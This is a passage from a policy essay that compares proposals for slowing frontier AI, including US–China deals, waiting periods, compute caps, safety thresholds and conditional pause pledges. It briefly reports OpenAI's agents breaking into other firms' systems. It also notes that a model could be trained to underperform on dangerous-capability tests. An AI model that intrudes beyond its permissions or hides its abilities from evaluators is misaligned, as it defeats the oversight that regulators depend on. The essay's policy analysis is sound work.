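| A | Slows down under a shared rising ceiling | Verified agreement | About ten years |
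| B | Slows down slightly and sabotages Chinese AI | Open conflict | The American lead, plus whatever sabotage adds |
| C ("burn the lead") | Slows down slightly | Race | A few months |
| D ("do nothing" or "default") | Races at full speed | Race | None |

Under Plan C, the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China, roughly half a year. Under Plan B, it tries to extend that lead by holding China back. A president could start with Plan B, but in the scenario it is the fallback when negotiations fail. They fail because the United States refuses to let China check American compliance, and China will not accept a deal on those terms.

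Plan B slows China by force, so it is not mutual restraint. It also brings back much of what Plan A is meant to avoid. Kokotajlo expects Plans B, C and D to run into the same dangers sooner, with more secrecy and conflict. He considers even a total shutdown much more reasonable than C or D. If he is right about why the talks would fail, Washington's best way to avoid needing Plan B is to accept Chinese inspectors.

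### Would politicians choose it?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead. Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

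Kokotajlo replies that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep one in computing power, and that negotiators could trade other concessions until both sides were satisfied. But Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, reports that the American share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. This would reduce the American advantage from ten to one to less than two to one. Davidson worries that if the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China might win the race that followed, which could leave a single dictator ruling the world. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increased this one.

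Kokotajlo also thinks political limits can shift quickly. His example is the Trump administration, which went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model. This is good evidence that a government can reverse itself quickly. But another reversal could end the deal, and the example gives no reason to think a government can keep a bargain with its main rival for ten years.

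Kokotajlo has conceded more to Richard Ngo, another critic, who argued that domestic concerns may shape each country's AI policy more than the race does. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe an American government that had already made some sacrifices. As a first step, he suggests making AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, compared with perhaps half and half now. He guesses this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. It would slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones.

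In July, Kokotajlo thought AI research was as likely as not to be fully automated by the end of 2028, so by his own estimate a deal in 2029 has an even chance of coming too late.

A related complaint is that the plan needs unusually wise leaders. Alexander says that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave realistically. He defends this by treating the scenario as a standard of comparison, so that a politician with another AI policy should be able to say where it leads and whether the result is better. But the plan's success depends on officials judging correctly which systems are safe, and Kokotajlo says his greatest worry is that they will approve something dangerous. Publishing the research would at least let academics and rival companies challenge the officials' judgments.

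Critics disagree about whether Plan A specifies too much or too little. Séb Krier objected that it "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* flatly denies. When *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticised the agreement itself, one of Plan A's authors defended how little structure it has. The agreement would provide transparency and the power to destroy computing capacity, and governments would otherwise handle disputes case by case. That defence makes Krier's objection look weak. The loose structure is the more serious problem, because two governments that disagree about a new system would have no agreed way to decide who is right.

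### What if AI progress stalls?

Readers of Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology, in which case slowing it would delay useful inventions for no good reason. Alexander answers that in such a world he is wrong about everything and little of this matters. Kokotajlo points out that people have been predicting for years that AI progress was about to stall, and that AI has overcome each supposed barrier within a couple of years.

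Neither answer accounts for the losses the plan would cause if the danger it guards against never arrived. The ceiling itself would do little harm, because a limit has no effect if nobody can reach it. Monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The larger losses would come from the other terms. Companies would have to publish research they now keep secret, which would weaken their incentive to fund it, and the United States would have moved much of its new computing capacity abroad.

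### Power in the hands of two governments

Plan A lets the American and Chinese governments decide which algorithms are safe and how companies may use computing power. A president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse that authority. Kokotajlo strongly rejects the suggestion that this risk makes the plan worse than the alternatives. He argues that in an uncontrolled race, even a six-month lead could give one company or government an unrivaled army of AI systems. Under a ceiling, competitors catch up, and published training records make it much harder for a president or chief executive to give AI systems secret loyalties.

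This is persuasive as a comparison with the race, but Kokotajlo admits that these protections are not sufficient. In one of his group's Plan A games, for example, the players solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Other countries would have limited means of resisting, since Alexander describes them as observers who only sort of have a vote. A commenter on the announcement also suggested that a frightened American government could take over the AI companies. That would eliminate, at least in the United States, the many competing companies that are supposed to keep power dispersed.

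### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Davidson's main objection is that if the deal fails after several good years, the data centres built in the meantime would speed up any intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement. Plan A restrains software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 600 times faster in 2040, after four. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

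A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* answered that some steps take time however much computing power is available. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result will not finish sooner with more chips. This makes the figure for 2040 hard to believe, but two weeks or a month would still be alarmingly short. Kokotajlo suggests that a year might shrink to a month by 2033.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. If the race was 99% likely to kill everyone, Davidson says, a faster version could hardly be worse. If the risk was 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to remove.

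The proposal relies on the threat of mutual destruction to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or join the race. To stop the Americans from soon rebuilding, it would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. It might not have even a few days to decide.

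Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centres would do enormous damage and says it should, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over ordinary trade disputes. They would act only to stop something worse. If they were not frightened enough to act, he thinks, the risk would probably be fairly low, and the world would still have gained several years of open research. But he also says that the damage from destruction grows every year as the economy comes to depend on AI. Governments will therefore tolerate more danger before acting, even as they have less time to respond.

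Davidson would begin the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. If the deal failed, countries that wanted to race would first have to build more hardware, which takes time. Governments could also switch to Plan A's approach later by allowing construction, but it would be very hard to persuade them to demolish data centres they had already built.

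Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version for several reasons. Governments can destroy a data centre but not an algorithm that has already been invented. New kinds of software are also more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar systems. And plentiful computing power would let developers choose designs that are easier to understand, even if they run ten times less efficiently. Davidson agrees that this last advantage is big but remains unsure which approach is safer. His case for starting with software is strongest if the deal is likely to break down, which the authors themselves think is probable and give as their reason for not going too slowly.

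## The view that only superintelligence and automated AI research should be limited

MIRI's treaty and Plan A would put most of the world's AI chips under supervision. Some supporters of restraint would instead limit only superintelligence, or the automated AI research that might produce it. They argue that a narrow limit would block the most dangerous step, keep most of the benefits of AI and require fewer concessions from each rival.

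### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, is the best-known call for such a limit. Signatories of the one-sentence statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that lasts until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

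Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch, and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed. The signatories are politically diverse, and the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists both Steve Bannon, the former Trump aide, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also signed this one, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

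Many signatories want other kinds of AI to advance quickly. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, favours powerful tools that help cure diseases but opposes autonomous machines smarter than people. Russell says the proposal only demands adequate safety measures and is not a ban "in the usual sense". This understates the proposal, since the text calls for a prohibition and nobody yet knows how to meet its first condition.

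A ban limited to superintelligence may also be easier for a government to accept. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a choice between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In their model, pausing serves each state's own interest if its fear of losing control of the AI is strong enough relative to what it hopes to gain by winning. But they think there is limited room for such a moratorium at present. They also cite the American Enterprise Institute's objection that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

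The Statement leaves a practical gap because a company can't be sure before training a system whether it will be superintelligent, which the institute defines as able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A law against the finished system could therefore take effect too late. Regulators need to limit something earlier, and the usual candidate is automated AI research.

### Why automated AI research?

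The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes two ways automating AI research could be dangerous. It could bring forward risks such as AI-designed viruses, leaving less time to prepare defences, and it could reduce the human oversight that might catch a problem. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos would happen every week or even every day.

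AI could still improve much faster than it does now without reaching that speed. IFP would move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work and to spreading existing AI through the economy. It also warns that if governments have no targeted rule ready when something goes wrong, a frightened public may demand a blunt one, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also slow down useful AI.

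### A waiting period for new models

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. It runs from routine jobs that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter training data, to full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. To draw a line between them, he proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially.

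The rule requires a set number of days of safety testing, which are easy to count once everyone agrees when the period starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), it starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (its trained parameters). Until the period ends, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The hash lets the auditor check the model's age without receiving a copy of the model.

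A company might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". Annawang proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. It would be harder to stop a company from disguising capabilities research as safety research. The fingerprint shows how old a model is but not what people do with it, so auditors would have to inspect the work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that auditors could do this with some practice, and that regulators could drop the exemption for safety research if companies abused it. The paper's version of the rule is stricter than Amodei's and would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

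In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton suggests restricting companies to publicly released models for their research. Outsiders could then see which models were allowed, though auditors would still have to check which ones companies were using. Brinton doesn't think this would slow AI enough by itself.

A fixed wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If a company produces a significantly better model every six months, a 60-day wait keeps it from using its best model for a third of the time. If it produces one every week, the wait keeps its research eight or nine models behind. This may help the rule win political support, because people who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically can expect the wait to have little effect.

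### Anthropic's voluntary delays

In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop stronger ones. The wait doesn't apply to safety and security work, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could get longer.

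Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work.

Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculated that even if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach a point of no return, and nothing useful happened during each wait, the policy would delay that point by only 84 days. He also objected that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors do.

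### How much time would the waits buy?

The AI Futures Project modelled these measures and published the results in December 2026. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median delays to the full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers, and to top-expert AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

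| Measure | Main assumption | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to top-expert AI | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14-day wait | Lasts throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

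The delays are modest because researchers can keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumed that research would stop, so his figure of 84 days overstated the delay from a 14-day wait. Amodei himself has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these figures even his longer wait would add less than half a year. Lifland welcomes the proposed wait as a first step but recommends a longer one.

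Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could therefore hurt Anthropic's business a good deal while hardly postponing the danger. It may still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to improve security, a benefit Lifland's estimate doesn't include.

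Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both rely on the same model, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a version in which AI learns more slowly to judge whether research has real value, because such judgments are hard to check. This version predicts top-expert AI in February 2029, or in June 2027 if this judgment improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. Changing this one disputed assumption moves the date by 20 months, several times more than any of the waits would.

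### A cap on research compute

Another approach limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, pacing cuts the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. The public would get much more use out of existing models, and the company could earn money from the diverted compute.

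The unit is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one AI chip, adjusted for differences between chips. The company logs every job, including who ran it and which model and data it used. Staff and AI systems then decide which jobs helped make AI more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

Larsen and Dean's site for the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), lists ways to cheat. A company could do research on computers that its records don't cover, or label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen say their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%.

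The AI Futures Project's August proposal deals with mislabelled research by requiring publication. Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research, and they would have to publish the results of that research and most of its code. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for it and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make it less useful. The proposal would also require companies to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

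A company can obey a percentage cap and still double its permitted research by doubling its data centres. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a hard limit on total research compute, with another limit on individual training runs as a backstop against evasion.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) treats combining the two as ideal, because caps slow research immediately while lags matter more later, when new models arrive quickly. Larsen and Dean think a cap alone would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year it gains to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

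*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) casts some doubt on whether compute for safety work should come from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, diverting compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, reduces an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% risk to 14%. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it could not show much benefit from a long slowdown.

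### Thresholds tied to proof of safety

Waits and caps apply whether or not a particular model is dangerous. Amodei also wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's own safety policy similarly pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that approach because the overall risk depends on several developers, which suggests that such a promise is hard for one company to keep alone.

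Under such limits, auditors must judge abilities and risks, which is harder than counting days or GPU-hours. The AI Futures Project suggests giving several independent assessors the same access as employees and averaging their estimates. For illustration, it supposes that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that would mean allowing each a risk of roughly 1% a month, a limit the group calls enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

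A company could train a model to underperform on dangerous tasks so that it appeared below the threshold. Assessors might detect this by training the model further on those tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared. They may find it harder to resist pressure from a company that wants its arguments accepted, or from a government that wants to punish one company and spare another.

In August the AI Futures Project called a risk limit of this kind its best guess at the ideal system, but said it would take time to prepare. By the end of November, its blog had published an argument against relying on one now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgments under great commercial pressure, and might approve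 unsafe models. Westover compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

These are good reasons not to rely on thresholds alone. As a stopgap, Westover prefers a six-month wait, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or a tight cap on research compute. But thresholds reward companies for making AI safer. A company that chose a safer but less efficient design might be allowed to proceed under a threshold, while a wait or a cap would delay it as much as everyone else.

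### Can anyone draw the line?

AI already does part of the work of building AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. However, IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August.

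There is therefore no clear boundary between AI assistance and automated research. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack measures that supporters never proposed.

The best reply is that a rule doesn't need a natural boundary. Speed limits are useful even though nothing special happens at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. A waiting period can also work despite some classification errors, because a company that secretly uses a new model in a few small projects gains much less than one that puts it in charge of the whole research programme.

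IFP adds that agreeing on a threshold in advance may help people who disagree about the future. Those who expect rapid self-improvement get protection, and those who don't can accept a rule they think will never apply.

### Would superintelligence arrive anyway?

Under a waiting period, human researchers and older models would keep working, and companies would keep building data centres. In the modelling, the waits only delay superintelligence. A freeze would go further by permanently barring companies from using models above a fixed level for AI research. Companies could still make better models, but the strongest ones could not help to build their successors. Even so, human researchers might eventually reach superintelligence with the permitted models.

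Supporters can answer that the narrow limit is meant to keep progress at an ordinary pace, which would give people longer to notice and correct problems. That is persuasive if the danger comes from automated research. If superintelligence would be dangerous however slowly people built it, supporters would also need the Statement's prohibition, backed by a limit that takes effect before superintelligence exists.

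### Would a rival notice a breach?

A narrow limit would require the two countries to give up less than a broad one, but it may require more intrusive inspection. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors enforcing a waiting period have to know which model a company's researchers are using and what they are asking it to do. Chinese inspectors would need access to this information inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and American inspectors inside DeepSeek and Moonshot. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside companies would be enough for a domestic rule, but an agreement with China would need monitoring equipment attached to the hardware.

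IFP wants the US government to develop such equipment now, build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify, and discuss verification with China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that AI's dependence on large amounts of compute from a specialised supply chain provides significant leverage. Control of that supply chain would help governments limit total compute, but it would not help them find out how a company was using the chips it already owned.

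A country might also adopt a narrow limit before it could verify that its rival was observing one. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that matters more as AI does more of the research. On these estimates, Washington could impose waits and caps for some months without inspecting Chinese laboratories and still stay ahead. To keep them for several years, it would have to either obtain reliable inspections or be willing to let China catch up.

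## The view that each side should hold back only if the other does

Limits on automated AI research raise the question of what American companies should do if Chinese companies continue the research. Several heads of leading AI companies say they would accept a slowdown, or even a pause, if their rivals did too. A complete pledge of this kind specifies what the speaker will do, which rivals must do the same, and what evidence would show that they had, so that a rival could work out exactly how to make the speaker stop. Most pledges so far leave out at least one of these parts.

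### What AI leaders have promised

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. He replied "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter. A single holdout anywhere would break that condition. In July he proposed a US-led watchdog with rules for all frontier models "no matter their country of origin", as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported. Such a body might help verify a pause if China would accept an American-led inspector.

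On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Its condition, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, was that well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stop on the same terms, with proof "that the others have actually stopped". CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) names the United States and China as the countries that matter most.

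Sam Altman of OpenAI has been vaguer. After his company's agents broke into other firms' systems in July, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. On 12 September, in a post quoted in Manton Reece's *Pacing the Frontier*, he agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised, without conditions, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He left further details for later. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, but he announced his own AI company soon after signing the 2023 letter, so his endorsement is weak evidence of what he would do.

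Amodei was the most explicit, writing on 6 December that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). A Chinese news report, *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026), adds that the agreement would have to be verifiable and that he thought it even less likely to last. Its headline, roughly "unless the whole world pauses AI research together, we won't stop either", may make his offer sound to Chinese readers like a refusal.

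All these people run American companies, except Hassabis, who runs the London laboratory of one. In September Parekh concluded that China's AI leaders were not writing similar essays about the risks, though that doesn't rule out a pledge in some other form. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses Anthropic's June proposal and its strict limitations, but it doesn't commit any Chinese company to anything.

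### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay sets out a plan in which the promises get weaker as more parties become involved. First, each frontier company would take in a team of outside evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what others did, and has since begun working with such evaluators.

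In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. The steps do not have to happen strictly in order.

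The evaluators matter to the later steps because somebody has to confirm that a company is holding back. However, Amodei's example is METR, an American organisation. METR's findings might assure OpenAI that Anthropic is holding back, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on them.

### Why he rejects a one-sided stop

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

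In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he linked the lead over China to safety. If America were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, America would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate everyone else. The lead therefore gives America time for safety work, and a one-sided stop would use up all of it. The actual lead is nearer six months than two years. Using the same share of it, a quarter, would allow about six weeks for safety, which happens to be the minimum length of Anthropic's pretraining delay.

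He would protect this budget with export controls on chips. Anthropic's policy paper on the lead argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America has defended its advantage in compute. This makes some sense, because a country about to overtake its rival has little reason to accept limits. But it means offering China mutual restraint while trying to slow its progress. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the September essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony".

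Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination, or how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. The essay *America First* questions whether restraint has to be mutual. If Chinese models depend heavily on American ones, a slowdown by American companies alone might work nearly as well as a global one, and much sooner. The argument is openly speculative, and nobody has measured how much of each Chinese release comes from American work.

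Amodei's own position leaves some room for acting alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. In December, Amodei described a global slowdown that he thinks is more realistic than a joint pause. Democracies would adopt controls that constrain China, and China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. Neither country would need to believe the other's promises, since each would be acting for its own reasons.

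### How two sincere pledges can leave both sides racing

A conditional pledge is supposed to remove the fear of being left behind. It can do that only if each side can see whether the other has stopped, the promise binds whoever made it, and one side goes first, a condition that is easy to overlook.

Suppose countries A and B each honestly promise to stop in any month if they saw that the other had stopped the month before. Both are racing when they make the promise. In month 1, each sees that the other was racing, so it keeps racing. The same thing happens every month after that, so neither country ever stops, even though both keep their promises. The table compares this with what happens if A stops without waiting for B.

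| Month | Nobody goes first | A goes first, for one month | A goes first, for two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | A stops, B races | A stops, B races |
| 2 | Both race | A races, B stops | Both stop |
| 3 | Both race | A stops, B races | Both stop |
| 4 | Both race | A races, B stops | Both stop |

If A stops for only one month, the countries take turns stopping for ever, because each responds to what the other did a month earlier. A has to stop for long enough that B notices and stops too, and A then sees that B has stopped. If it takes three months to find out what the other side is doing, A must stop for six months, and B will still be racing for the first three. That would be uncomfortable for the United States, whose lead is roughly half a year. If finding out took six months, the United States might lose its whole lead before China was due to stop.

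The example assumes perfect information and binding promises. One false report that B had cheated would set off the same alternation even after both had stopped, so a sensible pledge would allow time to check an accusation before resuming. An executive's statement is also only weakly binding, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a promise to keep its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did.

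If both sides started on an agreed date, neither would have to go first. According to Fortune (2026), AI employees sought a similar approach in their July statement, with ways to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. But somebody would have to negotiate the date, and the two sides would then be making an agreement instead of exchanging pledges.

Such a pledge is also much easier to make during a lull. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Like Amodei's pledge, this was conditional, but it had the opposite starting point. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so each only had to continue not testing. The two countries signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months after Kennedy's announcement.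 AI has had no comparable lull, although Altman says the July break-ins forced OpenAI to pause model training.

### Small steps and costly signals

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to make the first concession without risking much. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A country announces a small concession in advance, invites its rival to respond with a concession of the rival's own choosing, and carries out its own on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. It takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates, and keeps enough strength throughout to defend itself.

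In AI, the US government might begin by cutting its companies' capabilities research by 10% for three months. If research progress fell in proportion, the companies would lose about nine days of progress, compared with three months for a complete halt. If China matched the cut, both countries could cut another 20 percentage points, then 30, then 40, which would bring the research to a complete halt. These four rounds would take a year. Ten equal rounds would take two and a half years, which is probably too slow. If the first began in January 2027, the last would end in mid-2029, some months after the date by which Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated.

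Small steps are also hard for the other side to detect. China could not detect a 10% cut in American research without access to the companies' computers, whereas other countries can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from far away. The best opening moves would therefore sacrifice little but be easy to see, such as letting foreign inspectors into one data centre. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is easy to see and requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't require either country to hold anything back.

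The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why gestures that give up little may not be enough. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he treats the basic problem as uncertainty about whether the other side prefers mutual cooperation, as in a stag hunt, or wants to exploit anyone who cooperates. Both kinds of state will say they want to cooperate. A state can reassure its rival by making a concession that an exploiter would be unwilling to make, but that isn't too risky for a state that wants cooperation. One of his main cases is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions included a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops, announced in December 1988. A leader who was only pretending to want cooperation would have given up a lot by making these concessions.

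How much a country must give up to show that it wants a mutual halt depends on how quickly its rival could detect cheating. Suppose the United States gave up three months of its lead to persuade China to stop, intending to resume in secret. If China took a year to notice, the United States would gain nine months overall, so the sacrifice would be weak evidence of sincerity. If China noticed and resumed within a month, the United States would lose two months overall, so only a country that wanted a mutual halt would make the sacrifice. Better inspection therefore makes cheating harder and lets a country show its sincerity with a smaller sacrifice.

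By this standard, Anthropic's 14-day wait gives Beijing almost no information about American intentions. It may have more effect on other American companies. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on evaluators the same day, which is how Osgood's method is supposed to work. But the step required little sacrifice, and both companies answer to the same government.

### Should the United States pause first?

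The AI Futures Project proposes a much larger first step. In its response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development and turn to Plan B only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless. Amodei also wants to negotiate, but he would keep developing AI at a slower pace during the talks.

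Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. Lifland thinks the work will take many years. If Amodei is right, a lead of some months is valuable, and using it to impress Beijing could waste time America needs for safety work. If Lifland is right, that lead is too short for the work anyway and is best used to improve the odds of a lasting agreement.

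Even on Lifland's assumptions, a pause may be an unclear signal. The United States would keep its data centres and could restart quickly, so it would give up less than Gorbachev did when he disbanded units. If it tightened chip controls during the pause, China might conclude that the United States was only fixing a security problem. And any part of its lead that the United States gives up now will not be available later, when AI systems may be more dangerous.

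These objections are strong against an open-ended pause but weaker against one with a fixed end. If China's catch-up time is about a year, as the AI Futures Project estimated, a three-month pause would use about a quarter of it. Three months is too short to negotiate a treaty, but long enough for China to make some visible concession in return, or to decline. Either way, the United States would learn something useful about China's intentions, which it currently has to guess. This seems better than waiting for China to join a global pause or pausing with no date for a decision, provided that the United States tells China beforehand what response it hopes for.

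### When is a conditional pledge an excuse?

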